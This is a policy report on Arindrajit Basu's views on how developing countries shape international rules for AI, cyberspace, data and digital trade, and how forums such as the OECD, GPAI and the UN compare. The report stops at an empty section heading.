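# Arindrajit Basu on the Global South in multilateral AI governance

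## Who is Arindrajit Basu, and which bodies make international rules for AI?

Arindrajit Basu is an Indian lawyer and researcher who writes about the geopolitics of technology. He studies how states bargain over the rules for cyberspace, data flows, digital trade and, to a lesser extent, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of his work concerns developing countries, especially India. Since 2019, governments have used a series of forums to agree on principles for AI, starting with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) followed, then UNESCO (the UN agency for education, science and culture), a series of AI summits and, most recently, the UN General Assembly. These forums differ in whom they admit, who decides what they work on and how much force their texts carry.

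### Basu's work and posts

Basu studied law at the National University of Juridical Sciences in Kolkata and took a master's degree in public international law at Cambridge. Around 2020 he worked at the Centre for Internet and Society, a non-profit in Bengaluru that studies internet governance, privacy, openness and cyber-security. According to his Leiden University profile, he was its research lead and directed work on India's cyber diplomacy and data governance strategy.

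His early writing on AI dealt with policy inside India. In Analytics India Magazine's *In Conversation With Arindrajit Basu*, an interview from his time at the Centre, he argued that India should "constitutionalise AI" by using the rights in its constitution to make loose ethical principles specific. His example was an insurer whose algorithm learns that accidents are more common in crowded inner-city districts. If minorities tend to live in those districts, the algorithm will charge them more without using their identity. He said Indian courts had mostly not yet developed the law to deal with such indirect discrimination. He also wanted regulation to vary with how AI is used. A paper he wrote with Amber Sinha and Elonnai Hickok proposed starting from two questions: whether serious harm to people is likely, and whether existing science can reasonably establish how likely or severe it is.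 *Comments on the Working Document*, which he wrote with Shweta Mohandas and Ambika Tandon, applied the same constitutional approach to a July 2020 draft on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and welcomed it as a significant statement of intent.

In the interview, Basu also said that India, as a country that hopes to lead in world affairs, could lay down the rules for other emerging economies. He did not explain what part those economies would have in the rules. By 2025, he and a co-author were asking whether powers such as India would act for the wider developing world or mainly for themselves.

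His international work is mostly about cyberspace and data. *Politics by other means* (Basu, 2019) is about global governance in cyberspace, and a 2023 book chapter covers what he calls India's "passive" multi-stakeholder cyber diplomacy. With Arun Sukumar, a scholar of international relations, he published articles on China and Russia in the UN cybercrime negotiations (2024) and on the US preference for informal arrangements on data (2025). AI is the main subject of an October 2022 piece on negotiating AI standards for the Indo-Pacific, which the Centre for Internet and Society lists among his contributions. Anyone who cites Basu on "global governance" therefore has to check which technology the text is about, because an argument about cyber norms may not hold for AI.

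Biographies of Basu disagree about some of his posts. He is an external, self-funded doctoral candidate at Leiden University, which describes his topic as how "swing states" engage with the international order in cyberspace. New America, a think tank in Washington, describes the topic as "Sovereignty and order contestation in cyberspace" and lists him as a non-resident fellow in its Planetary Politics programme. The Carnegie Endowment lists him as a member of its *Digital Democracy Network*, a group of researchers and activists who are not Carnegie staff. Carnegie takes no institutional position on what its authors argue.

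It is unclear whether Basu still consults on digitalisation and human rights for the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Leiden, New America and Carnegie describe the consultancy in the present tense, and UNDP lists him as a digital rights researcher, but a biography from the Datasphere Initiative, where he has been a fellow, puts the work in the past. None of these profiles is dated. The profiles also disagree about whether he is still at the Centre for Internet and Society. The Datasphere Initiative and EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber-diplomacy project, list him as a non-resident fellow there, while Leiden, New America and Carnegie describe his time there as over.

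### The terms of the argument

"Global South" means developing countries as a political group. The term arose during the Vietnam War as a name for countries that resented political and economic exploitation by the North. In E-IR's *Cyber Diplomacy and the Rise of the “Global South”* (June 2025), André Barrinha, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, and Basu accept the common criticisms that these countries have little in common and that many are not in the south. They reply that the term was not coined to be geographically accurate, and they treat it as a "mood" that developing countries share as they look for their own way in a contested world.

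The Global South has no membership list, so a count of its countries in an AI forum can vary by several depending on how the person counting treats borderline cases. According to the article, China's president has placed his country at the "forefront" of the Global South without quite counting it as a member. The article includes Mexico among the Global South's emerging powers, but Mexico also belongs to the OECD.

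A multilateral process takes place between governments, while a multi-stakeholder process also includes companies, civil society and independent experts. A norm is a shared expectation of how states should behave and usually has no legal force.

In cyber diplomacy, these words distinguish political camps. Barrinha and Basu describe a US-led group that favours non-binding norms and multi-stakeholder governance, and a group around Russia and China that wants a binding treaty and multilateral governance. Countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa have committed to neither side, and are known as "swing states" or "digital deciders", a label from a 2018 New America report. When the UN was preparing its Global Digital Compact, the G77, the main bloc of developing countries there, joined China in calling for "multilateral and transparent approaches to digital governance". Barrinha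 and Basu trace that call to a long-standing worry that private companies use the multi-stakeholder model for profit at the expense of development. Both models have drawbacks, since a strictly multilateral forum gives each member government a voice but excludes that country's own researchers and campaigners, while a multi-stakeholder forum admits them along with the largest technology companies.

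### The forums

By October 2023, Global Partners Digital had identified more than 50 international initiatives on AI governance, nearly a quarter of them in the UN system. Sengupta (2026) reports this count in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, a briefing note for the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi. Seven forums and texts matter most for this report.

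| Forum or text | Date | Who may join | Who sets the agenda | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019; revisions in 2023 and 2024 | OECD members; other countries may adhere | An OECD committee proposes the text and the OECD Council adopts it | No, but adherents make a political commitment |
| GPAI | June 2020; merger with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 | Countries that adhere to the OECD text, meet two further conditions and win the consensus of existing members | A plenary of members, on proposals from a mixed steering group | No; it produces research, guidance and tools |
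| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | All UNESCO member states | Member states | No |
| AI summits | From November 2023 | Mostly those whom the host invites | The host government | No; signing is optional |
| UN Global Digital Compact | 2024 | All UN member states | UN member states, by negotiation | No, but states make a political commitment |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 2025 | 40 individual experts, from a list that the Secretary-General submits | The panel, within a General Assembly mandate | No; it supplies evidence |
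| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 2025 | States, with civil society, industry and scientists | UN member states, under a General Assembly resolution | No; it is a forum for discussion |

The OECD went first, through a procedure that let some countries sign a text they had no vote on. According to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisation's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee drafted a text from their work, approved it in March and sent it to the OECD Council, which adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May. All 36 OECD members at the time signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according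 to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Colombia and Costa Rica have since become members. The other four may well influence drafts informally, but only the OECD's own committee and Council can propose, adopt and revise the text.

The Recommendation sets out five principles for trustworthy AI, among them human rights, transparency and accountability, and five recommendations for national policy. OECD recommendations are not legally binding, but they express a political commitment that adherents are expected to do their best to carry out. The OECD now counts 47 adherents, and the text has also influenced others. Within weeks of its adoption, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, welcomed principles drawn from it. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the UN have since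 used the OECD's definition of an AI system in their own frameworks. The Recommendation can therefore matter to a country outside the OECD, because its wording can later appear in laws and standards that the country's companies have to meet.

GPAI began as a separate body. Fourteen countries, including India, Mexico and Singapore, and the European Union founded it on 15 June 2020, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). A council of governments originally made the major decisions, including those on membership. An elected steering committee drew up the work plans, and non-government representatives outnumbered governments on it by six to five, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*.

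GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI at a meeting in New Delhi in July 2024. The merged partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Serbia, Senegal and Singapore. The OECD (2024) said it aimed to admit more developing and emerging economies "committed to the OECD Recommendation". Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, which brought the total to 46 countries and the European Union.

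The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out the entry rules. A candidate must adhere to the OECD Recommendation, show that it actively advances responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts with enough knowledge of AI. It pays €20,000 a year, and the existing members must agree by consensus to admit it. The fee is small for most governments, but a small or poor state is likely to have more trouble finding the experts. The consensus rule also lets a single member block a candidate.

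Members take part in GPAI "on equal footing", so Senegal has the same formal standing as Germany, under principles that Germany helped to adopt and Senegal accepted later. The plenary meets twice a year, approves the work programme and decides on new members. Business, civil society and trade unions attend it as observers without a vote, though business and civil society also have seats on the steering group that prepares proposals. GPAI (2026) plans a policy toolkit for governments "in co-creation with" countries and regions beyond its membership, which lets them shape the toolkit but gives them no say over the work programme.

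UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI covers far more states. Sengupta notes that 193 states adopted it in 2021 and that it applies to all 194 UNESCO members. Like the OECD text, it addresses human rights, transparency and human oversight, and it adds guidance for fields such as education, health, gender equality and the environment. UNESCO recommendations do not bind states either, but this one has had some effect in developing regions. Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean based their Santiago Declaration of 2023 on it and went on to form an intergovernmental council on AI.

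The AI summits have no charter and no standing membership. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea the second in 2024, France the third in 2025 with India as co-chair, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Attendance grew from 28 states at the first to more than 100 by the third, according to the Observer Research Foundation (ORF, 2026), an Indian think tank. The host has a good deal of control. According to the AI Now Institute, a US research group, the summits are typically invitation-only, and their theme has moved from safety to "action" and then to "impact" as the hosts changed. A rotating chair gives a developing country a real chance to set the agenda for one meeting, but the next host may not keep to it. Countries also don't have to sign the summit declarations. In Paris, 61 countries endorsed the declaration while Britain and the United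 States refused, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026).

At the UN, every member state has a seat from the start. The 2024 Global Digital Compact covers digital cooperation in general. According to Sengupta, it commits all member states to a multi-stakeholder approach to AI governance based on human rights, and to building capacity, particularly in developing countries. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies, neither of which can impose rules on governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to supply evidence, and in February 2026 the Secretary-General sent the Assembly a list of 40 experts from every region to serve on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings states together with companies, scientists and civil society to compare practice and make their policies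 more compatible.

Sengupta describes the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The UN bodies, which are open to every country, are the newest of the seven and began work after the OECD's definitions were already in wide use. A government in Africa or South Asia may therefore have a full vote at the UN but still work with definitions that other countries settled at the OECD years earlier.

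## What has Basu said about the forums that govern AI?

Basu's published comments on AI forums deal mainly with the OECD principles and GPAI. He wrote about each with a co-author, soon after governments set it up. He does not appear to have published anything on UNESCO's AI recommendation, the AI summits or the UN's AI panel and dialogue. *Politics by other means*, from October 2019, contains his fullest argument about how states should make international rules, but it is about cyberspace and does not mention AI.

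### Contestation and red lines

Basu wrote the essay alone, in response to one by Dennis Broeders, a scholar at Leiden University. Basu's first premise is that politics shaped the technical internet from the start, whereas Broeders described it as "relatively untouched by geopolitics" for much of its existence. During the Cold War, Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, worked on a communications network that could keep running after a nuclear war destroyed parts of it. By Basu's account, the idea grew into ARPANET, which the US Department of Defense funded, and left the United States with largely unchallenged influence over the internet until the 1990s.

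He then argues that technical solutions depend on how people frame a problem. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance, some groups wanted to protect personal data from governments and companies, so they developed encryption standards and privacy tools. Intelligence agencies wanted to find dangerous people in large amounts of data, so they expanded surveillance. Engineering alone cannot settle which aim should come first. Basu therefore thinks a purely technical approach to internet governance hides inequalities of power.

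His third premise is that pressure from excluded groups makes governance fairer. His example is ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. He argues that the US government had no technical need to give up its oversight of ICANN, and did so because states and other groups who felt "disregarded" had pressed for the change. This is a single case, and he does not show that poorer countries gained much influence from the change.

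Basu also thinks that the United States can no longer dictate the rules even if it wants to. When China's standard for third-generation mobile networks failed abroad, its government learned how much companies gain when their standard is adopted first. It then promoted Chinese standards at bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications.

Basu therefore concludes that a long, open contest is better than letting "a select group of states" decide. In 2019 the UN had two groups on state behaviour in cyberspace, a closed group of governmental experts and a working group open to all members. The United States and its NATO allies had voted against creating the open group, while Russia, China and their partners had voted against reviving the expert group. Most countries had voted for both. Basu expected the two groups to reach some similar rules because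 every government has an economic interest in a fairly stable cyberspace.

Basu wanted the contest to produce both "red lines" and softer norms. The red lines would come from international humanitarian law, which limits how parties may fight a war. They would bar states from cyber operations intended to harm civilians and require every operation to be necessary and proportionate. The softer norms would include protecting election systems and not forcing companies to help with surveillance abroad. Basu admits that even the red lines are hard to agree on. A dispute over humanitarian law contributed to the collapse of UN expert talks in 2017. States that stay silent keep their freedom to operate, and those willing to accept limits see no process for censuring others that break them. It is also hard to prove who carried out an attack.

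The argument for open contestation could apply to AI with little change. The red lines are harder to transfer because much AI policy concerns lending, hiring or policing within one country, where the laws of war are usually irrelevant.

Near the end of the essay, Basu could name only six states that had publicly set out how international law applies in cyberspace: Britain, France, Germany, Estonia, Cuba and the United States. He wanted emerging economies to "get into the game". Inclusion, as he means it, therefore requires developing countries to take positions in a forum as well as have access to it.

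His example of a country doing so is India at the 2019 G20 summit in Osaka. With the other BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa), India stressed how data could help emerging economies develop. It also argued that states have a right to govern data within their borders, and it declined to join a Japanese initiative for the free flow of data. Vijay Gokhale, then India's foreign secretary, said countries should not discuss data flows in limited groups outside the World Trade Organization (WTO), because this would prevent an inclusive discussion. Basu wanted emerging economies to keep taking such positions and extend them to security.

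### The OECD principles

In *What is the problem with ‘Ethical AI’?*, Basu and Pranav MB, who both worked at the Centre for Internet and Society, criticised the OECD principles soon after their adoption in 2019. They argued that "ethical AI" turns legal duties into voluntary promises. They did not discuss who drafted the principles.

They compared how the OECD, Google and NITI Aayog dealt with privacy, equality and due process. Most of the principles used loose phrases such as "seek to avoid" or "encourage". The main exception was NITI Aayog's call for a national data protection framework. People can go to court if their constitutional rights are violated, but they may have no way to enforce a company's promise to encourage fairness.

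Basu and Pranav MB draw on Brett Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute to explain why ethical codes work better in medicine than in AI. Doctors share a duty to their patients, have a long professional history to draw on and face legal penalties. AI developers mostly answer to their employers and have few established methods for putting principles into practice. Basu and Pranav MB would keep ethics for questions the law leaves open. They give the example of Project Maven, a US military effort to study battlefield images with AI. It broke no law they knew of, but about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against their company's part in it.

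This criticism fits company guidelines better than it fits the OECD text. Governments that sign the OECD principles can pass laws to carry them out, so the principles need not weaken any existing right. The authors also suspect companies of using ethics to avoid regulation, whereas in the cyberspace essay Basu praised Microsoft for its leadership on cyber norms. He added that Microsoft's success would depend on how well it worked with the UN and multi-stakeholder bodies.

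Basu and Pranav MB saw no need for a new "law of artificial intelligence". A few months later, Basu wrote in *We need a better AI vision* (2019) that India needs a law to regulate AI's impact. The two positions are compatible if the new law applies existing constitutional rights to AI, which is roughly what he proposed.

### GPAI and the D10

In August 2020, Basu and Justin Sherman, an American technology policy researcher, compared GPAI with the "D10" in *Two New Democratic Coalitions on 5G and AI Technologies* (Basu and Sherman, 2020). The article appeared in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. The D10 was a British-led group of democracies, made up of the G7 countries plus Australia, India and South Korea, that aimed to find alternatives to 5G equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

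The D10 had a clear aim, but its members disagreed about how strongly to oppose Huawei. Australia had joined the United States in opposing the company, while South Korea had not banned it. Basu and Sherman thought the group would achieve more by working together in standards bodies and supporting its own industries than through separate national bans.

GPAI's aims were much vaguer. It had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, but Basu and Sherman could find no work plan and no stated goals for the short, medium or long term. They also could not tell what GPAI would add to the Partnership on AI, a body of more than 100 companies and civil society groups with a similar research agenda but no government members. The United States was at first sceptical for much the same reason, but dropped its opposition because it wanted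 to counter China's authoritarian uses of AI.

India's position on data was another difficulty. According to Basu and Sherman, every GPAI member except India and Slovenia had signed the Osaka Track, the Japanese initiative that India declined to join in 2019. The Osaka Track promotes "data free flow with trust", meaning data should cross borders freely with certain safeguards, and was meant to encourage rule-making on e-commerce at the WTO. They thought GPAI's members would have to find some common ground on data if the partnership was to succeed.

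In the cyberspace essay, Basu approved of India's refusal to discuss data flows in limited groups. A year later India belonged to GPAI, a limited group with its own working party on data governance. India could defend this by saying that GPAI produced research and did not negotiate trade rules. Basu and Sherman do not discuss whether India's earlier objection applied to GPAI.

### Small groups and inclusion

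Basu and Sherman use the Lysøen Declaration to show that a small coalition can succeed. It began as an agreement between Canada and Norway on "human security", and eleven other countries and several non-governmental organisations later joined. Basu and Sherman credit it with the ban on landmines, the Kimberley Process against the trade in conflict diamonds and the International Criminal Court. Different members led on different issues, and civil society took part. They contrast this with the US-led coalition that invaded Iraq, which they describe as rigid and hierarchical.

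They conclude that a limited membership with shared aims can make a group "more agile and incisive". They also say that having more stakeholders increases the potential for large-scale action, even if it makes coordination harder. The example supports small groups less than they suggest. Canada and Norway signed the declaration in May 1998, some months after governments had signed the landmine treaty, and both that treaty and the court's statute were open to any state. A small group may have helped to start the work, but the results depended on many more countries.

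Basu and Sherman say that GPAI may need more members if it is to influence global norms, but the outsiders they discuss are China and Russia rather than developing countries more broadly. They point to the two countries' economic, technological and demographic weight and suggest that GPAI consider some form of engagement with them and with "other autocracies". Their examples of democracies missing from the D10 are Israel and Norway. They do not discuss what a poorer country might want from either group, or how limits on Chinese technology would affect countries that buy it. Their list of GPAI's members also leaves out Mexico, a founding member.

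They want GPAI to expand only after its founders have agreed on "key principles and mechanisms of engagement". A country that joined later would therefore have to accept principles set by others, as Senegal did with the OECD text.

The authors insisted that neither coalition could ever replace the UN's inclusive processes. But with those negotiations deadlocked, they thought small groups could meet short-term strategic goals, such as limiting the spread of Chinese AI and 5G, and prepare the ground for global norms.

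This is hard to reconcile with the cyberspace essay, in which Basu contrasted a "politics of inclusion" with a "politics of convenience" that serves states' strategic interests. The two texts are most consistent if small groups only propose rules and an inclusive forum remains free to change them. But wording that a small group settles early, such as the OECD's definition of an AI system, can be hard to change later, and Basu and Sherman offer no safeguard against this. The article does not show that Basu changed his mind, because the earlier essay dealt with a different subject and he wrote it without Sherman.

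### GPAI after 2020

GPAI now has a work plan. Its council met in New Delhi in February 2026, co-chaired by ministers from Singapore and South Korea. According to the co-chairs' statement, GPAI is collecting data on computing capacity and AI investment, and studying AI agents and AI's effects on agriculture. It also plans to make it easier for organisations to report under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code of conduct that began in the G7. The 2024 merger with the OECD's AI work dealt with part of the earlier worry about duplication.

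None of the key projects in the statement concerns cross-border data flows. GPAI seems to have found enough to do without settling the disagreement that Basu and Sherman thought it would have to. India's distance from the Osaka Track did not marginalize it in GPAI either. It was elected to chair GPAI's council and hosted the meeting where the merger was agreed.

China and Russia are still not members of GPAI. Countries that have joined include Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, which the 2020 article did not consider as candidates. The co-chairs want to keep expanding "on the basis of shared values", but one of the two newest members is Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy. GPAI is now hard to describe as a coalition of democracies, which was its main attraction for Basu and Sherman.

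### India as a model for emerging economies

Basu told Analytics India Magazine that India could lay down rules for other emerging economies, repeating almost word for word a sentence from his October 2019 essay on India's AI vision. NITI Aayog's national strategy had proposed that India become a "garage" for AI in emerging economies, a place to develop systems that others could then use. In the essay, Basu feared that this would make Indians "guinea pigs" at the cost of their rights. He preferred another reading, in which India would lead and "work with other emerging economies" on a rights-based global approach to AI. He does not say how those countries would take part or what would happen if they disagreed with India.

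In 2020 Mohandas, Basu and a third author connected the idea to GPAI. They wrote that India's tradition of fundamental rights could strengthen its position there and set it apart from countries that promote authoritarian approaches to technology. They mostly described a benefit to India, but they also wanted India to lead emerging economies in framing norms for AI.

Other countries could copy the practical side of the model more easily than Indian case law. Basu told Analytics India Magazine that governments should first identify a specific gap and use AI only if it can fill that gap. He praised a project that used data to advise farmers in Andhra Pradesh and Karnataka on when to sow. The project sent its advice by text message because few farmers had smartphones or internet access. According to NITI Aayog, crop yields rose by 10 to 30 per cent. Basu criticised a draft Indian rule that would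 have required online platforms to filter unlawful content automatically. Its drafters had not considered the cost, or whether filters developed in the West would work in Indian languages.

In the interview, Basu said that fundamental rights apply whenever the state is involved in a public function, so a company that supplies AI for a public service should have to respect them. India's own practice already fell short of this standard. In the 2019 essay, he reported that police in Punjab were using facial recognition on digitised criminal records, and that a national agency had invited bids for a countrywide system. He warned that such systems treat people as presumed criminals and could discourage dissent. Another country could adopt similar legal principles, but would need judges willing to enforce them.

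## How does Basu think developing countries can shape digital rules?

Basu's main writings on how developing countries can influence international rules cover cybersecurity, cybercrime, data and digital trade. He mentions AI only briefly, noting that trade rules could stop governments from demanding a company's source code to audit its algorithms. He also cautions against applying findings from one forum to another. In *Ideological Agnosticism and Selective Engagement*, Basu (2024) writes that India's approach to cyber norms "may not apply to how India sees other global forums".

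Most of this work describes how states behave, and Basu makes fewer recommendations. He wants developing countries to defend their own security and development interests instead of following a great power, and he wants India to join trade talks without giving up its freedom to regulate at home.

### From expert groups to open talks

In their E-IR article, Barrinha and Basu describe three blocs in cyber diplomacy: the US-led camp, the camp around Russia and China, and the swing states. Some swing states are undecided, while others belong to a group, which also includes Mexico, that wants a third path. The swing states are therefore a bloc only in that both camps want their support.

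Russia began the UN debate in the late 1990s by proposing a treaty to ban electronic and information weapons. Small groups of governmental experts then took up the subject. There were five such groups between 2004 and 2018, according to ENSURED, an EU-funded research project. Experts from developing countries attended from the first meeting, but the great powers treated the talks mainly as arms control among themselves. South Africa, Brazil and Kenya later pushed for more attention to capacity-building, or help with the skills and institutions a country needs to protect its networks.

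In 2018 the General Assembly approved the open working group alongside a sixth expert group. A committee also open to every member state began negotiating a cybercrime convention in 2022. Barrinha and Basu think these open talks drew many governments into a field they had left to the great powers. The African Group and the G77 now make frequent statements.

More participation has not led to strong rules. Neither the expert groups nor the working groups could bind states. The second and last working group finished in July 2025, and Joe Devanny, a researcher on cyber diplomacy, wrote in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025) that the congratulations were out of proportion to the results.

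### How the Global South negotiates

Barrinha and Basu find three kinds of behaviour in the Global South:

- **Neutrality.** Most developing countries avoid taking sides on whether governments should control cyberspace or whether it needs new law. Iran and North Korea are exceptions who side with Russia and China, while some smaller countries lean towards the United States.
- **Selective engagement.** Governments speak up when a rule affects their security or development. In the talks on the Global Digital Compact, for example, the G77 and China asked for fair cross-border data flows that bring the most benefit for development.
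- **Partnerships on all sides.** Some governments rejected US warnings about surveillance through Chinese equipment, partly because the United States and its intelligence allies also spy on foreign officials.

The cybercrime talks are one test of the claim about neutrality. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) examined six sets of written proposals, along with recorded statements, from February 2022 to September 2023. They found that Russia and China both made proposals that went well beyond crime and would have restricted foreign spying and given governments more control over internet companies. Russia also tried, without China's support, to delete the article on human rights safeguards.

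The two researchers recorded who backed and who opposed these proposals in September 2023. Developing countries were on both sides:

| Proposal from Russia, China or both | Supporters | Some of the developing countries against |
|---|---|---|
| Remove grounds for refusing another state's request for legal assistance | Egypt, Morocco, Tanzania | Algeria, Brazil, Ghana, Kenya, Philippines |
| Weaken human rights safeguards | Burkina Faso, Venezuela, Vietnam | Brazil, Laos, Namibia, Senegal, Uganda |
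| Make it easier to collect data and transfer it between states | Belarus, Cuba, Pakistan | Brazil, Cabo Verde, Malaysia, Senegal |
| Extend states' jurisdiction beyond their borders | Belarus, Nicaragua, Syria | Paraguay, South Africa |

Sukumar and Basu conclude that many developing countries and emerging powers "largely remained silent". That is true of most UN members, but more than a dozen developing countries opposed the proposal on legal assistance. Among the swing states, Brazil and Mexico each opposed three of the proposals, South Africa opposed one, and India and Indonesia do not appear on either side of any.

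The silence is hard to interpret because a government may be neutral, may have too few diplomats to follow every clause, or may have objected in closed meetings that the study could not cover. Hulvey, a political scientist who analysed statements from UN cybersecurity talks and ran an experiment with diplomats, found widespread ideological polarisation. There could still be a large neutral group, since states that say little leave little text to analyse, but the finding suggests that neutrality is less common among the states that do speak.

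These divisions support the objection that the Global South is too varied to act together. The shared "mood" that Barrinha and Basu describe may explain why the G77 can agree on a statement about development, but cannot explain why Ghana and Tanzania took opposite sides on legal assistance. Joint action therefore looks more likely on capacity-building and development than on human rights or police powers.

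The talks also show that developing countries can want a new forum without wanting its sponsor's rules. Most countries in Asia and Africa had not signed the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's earlier treaty on cybercrime. Russia told them that the convention had failed because they had no part in writing it. Many developing states supported Russia's call for UN negotiations, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*, but few endorsed Russia's most far-reaching proposals.

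The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. According to *The UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025), a seminar summary from the Indian think tank CSEP, it is the UN's first legally binding instrument on cybercrime. The chair's 2023 draft left out several Russian and Chinese proposals, but civil society groups still criticised the agreed text for weak human rights safeguards and broad surveillance powers.

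### India's "passive" diplomacy

Basu has written more about India than about any other swing state. With Karthik Nachiappan, who studies how India negotiates international agreements, he described India's approach to cyber norms as one of "silence and ambiguity". They noted in *Will India negotiate in cyberspace?* (2020) that India had joined five of the six expert groups without publicly stating its position on their work. India voted for both the rival US and Russian resolutions in 2018. It then supported Russia's resolution on a cybercrime treaty, but also joined GPAI and the D10, two coalitions that excluded Russia and China.

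They thought India might become more assertive because of its technology disputes with China, new government bodies for cyber policy, and growing interest from researchers and campaigners. In a January 2024 essay that drew on two book chapters from 2023, Basu still found India relatively passive. In 2023 he also published "India's 'passive' multistakeholder cyber diplomacy" in *Building an International Cybersecurity Regime*, a collection edited by Johnstone, Sukumar and Trachtman.

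He explains the passivity with three factors from Nachiappan's research:

- **Interests.** Cyberattacks have hit India's power grids, health systems and nuclear plants, but voluntary UN norms are unlikely to stop them. India therefore puts more effort into agreements with individual countries and small coalitions.
- **Government capacity.** Several ministries and agencies deal with cybersecurity, but they have made little effort to develop a common position for the UN.
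- **Domestic pressure.** Campaigners and companies concentrate on Indian laws that affect them directly, so the government has little reason to explain its position abroad.

Basu contrasts this with the WTO, where India argues its case on digital trade in detail. WTO rules are binding, so ministries, companies and campaigners all try to influence India's position. But the cybercrime convention was going to be binding too, and India still took no recorded side on the Russian and Chinese proposals. Whether a text is binding may therefore matter less than whether powerful groups at home expect to gain or lose from it.

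India has spoken up on some issues, such as protecting supply chains and critical infrastructure. It has also repeatedly proposed a Global Cybersecurity Cooperation Portal where countries could share documents and find training, which it says would especially help developing countries. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) puts more weight on such efforts and argues that India wants a constructive or even leading role in UN debates on state behaviour. The two accounts differ mainly on what counts as leadership. Basu says India prefers to offer practical models, such as its digital public infrastructure, and to avoid abstract disputes.

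Basu's advice has become less insistent. In *Cyberspace and External Affairs*, a memorandum that followed a 2018 symposium, he and Hickok gave reasons for India to lead on cyber norms. In 2020 he and Nachiappan said it was in India's strategic interest to shape the rules rather than have to accept others' rules. In the 2024 essay he says only that shaping the rules should "arguably" be part of India's ambition to lead, and he sees an advantage in staying uncommitted. For example, India could restrict Chinese companies' role in its 5G trials after the 2020 border clash without having to reconcile the decision with an ideological position. His clearest recommendation in that essay is that India's partners work with it on specific problems.

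### Does sovereignty challenge power or entrench it?

Basu defends digital sovereignty, but not every use of it. In SDG Action's *Digital sovereignty can further human rights*, he asks whether a claim of sovereignty challenges a dominant actor's power or entrenches it. He made a similar case in a 2023 essay. According to Feldstein's summary in *New Digital Dilemmas* (2023), Basu argued that sovereignty can help smaller states protect their interests against large states and multinational companies.

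The European Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because US intelligence agencies could collect it without adequate privacy protection or means of redress. Basu approves because the court used European law to protect citizens from a more powerful state's surveillance. In response to the ruling, President Biden limited the purposes for which US agencies could collect such data in 2022, and the EU later accepted a new framework for transfers. But American companies need the EU's huge market. A small developing country that blocked data transfers would probably hurt its own businesses more than it hurt the United States.

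Developing countries have long resisted binding WTO rules on digital trade. Such rules could stop them from demanding source code, charging customs duties on electronic transmissions or helping local businesses. Basu sees their resistance as a challenge to unequal power but does not want them to leave the negotiations. *Can the WTO build consensus on digital trade?* (Basu, 2021) called the WTO the closest the trading system can come to a level playing field. In 2022, Basu recommended that India push for a modular agreement that countries could adopt one part at a time as they developed their own laws. His model was a digital trade agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand.

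India stayed out of the WTO's e-commerce agreement. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, 91 members are considering how to bring that agreement into the WTO, while India and South Africa argue that such deals bypass the WTO's consensus rule. A group of 91 must include many developing countries, so developing countries do not all defend policy space in the same way. India has become more flexible outside the WTO. Jain writes in *India-UK Trade Deal Sets a New Benchmark for India's Digital Trade* that India's 2025 deal with Britain goes considerably further on digital trade than its earlier agreements. This is closer to the gradual approach that Basu recommended, but other developing countries have no say in a deal between two countries.

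Māori in New Zealand claim authority over data about their community, which they regard as part of their cultural heritage. They have used legal processes to make sure that others collect and store their health data in line with Māori values. The community claims this sovereignty for itself without relying on a state, so a government that defends its policy space abroad could face a similar claim from its own citizens.

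Basu says that governments often use sovereignty to justify internet shutdowns and censorship, and gives China's "Great Firewall" as an example. Such claims strengthen the state against people with much less power. He wants international human rights law to apply online so that others can hold these governments to account. But he does not want to give up on sovereignty, because he says human rights alone cannot correct large inequalities of power.

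The test works less well when a policy does both. China's controls keep out powerful American companies and silence Chinese citizens. Basu condemns them for their effect on citizens, but he does not explain how to weigh the two effects in a closer case.

Zimbabwe's government worried that Starlink, the American satellite internet service, would weaken its control over telecommunications. In 2024 the regulator gave exclusive distribution rights to a company whose owner has close ties to the presidency. In *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, a Carnegie collection introduced by Feldstein (2025), Lillian Nalwoga warns that this could allow political interference and surveillance. The arrangement may limit a foreign company's power but also give the government more power over users.

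Iginio Gagliardone, whose essay appeared alongside Basu's in 2023, was more doubtful that sovereignty would benefit poorer countries. According to Feldstein, Gagliardone argued that supporters of sovereignty had neglected what it means for postcolonial states, and he used African experience to question China's claim that an internet with borders would benefit the Global South.

### The US turn to informal data rules

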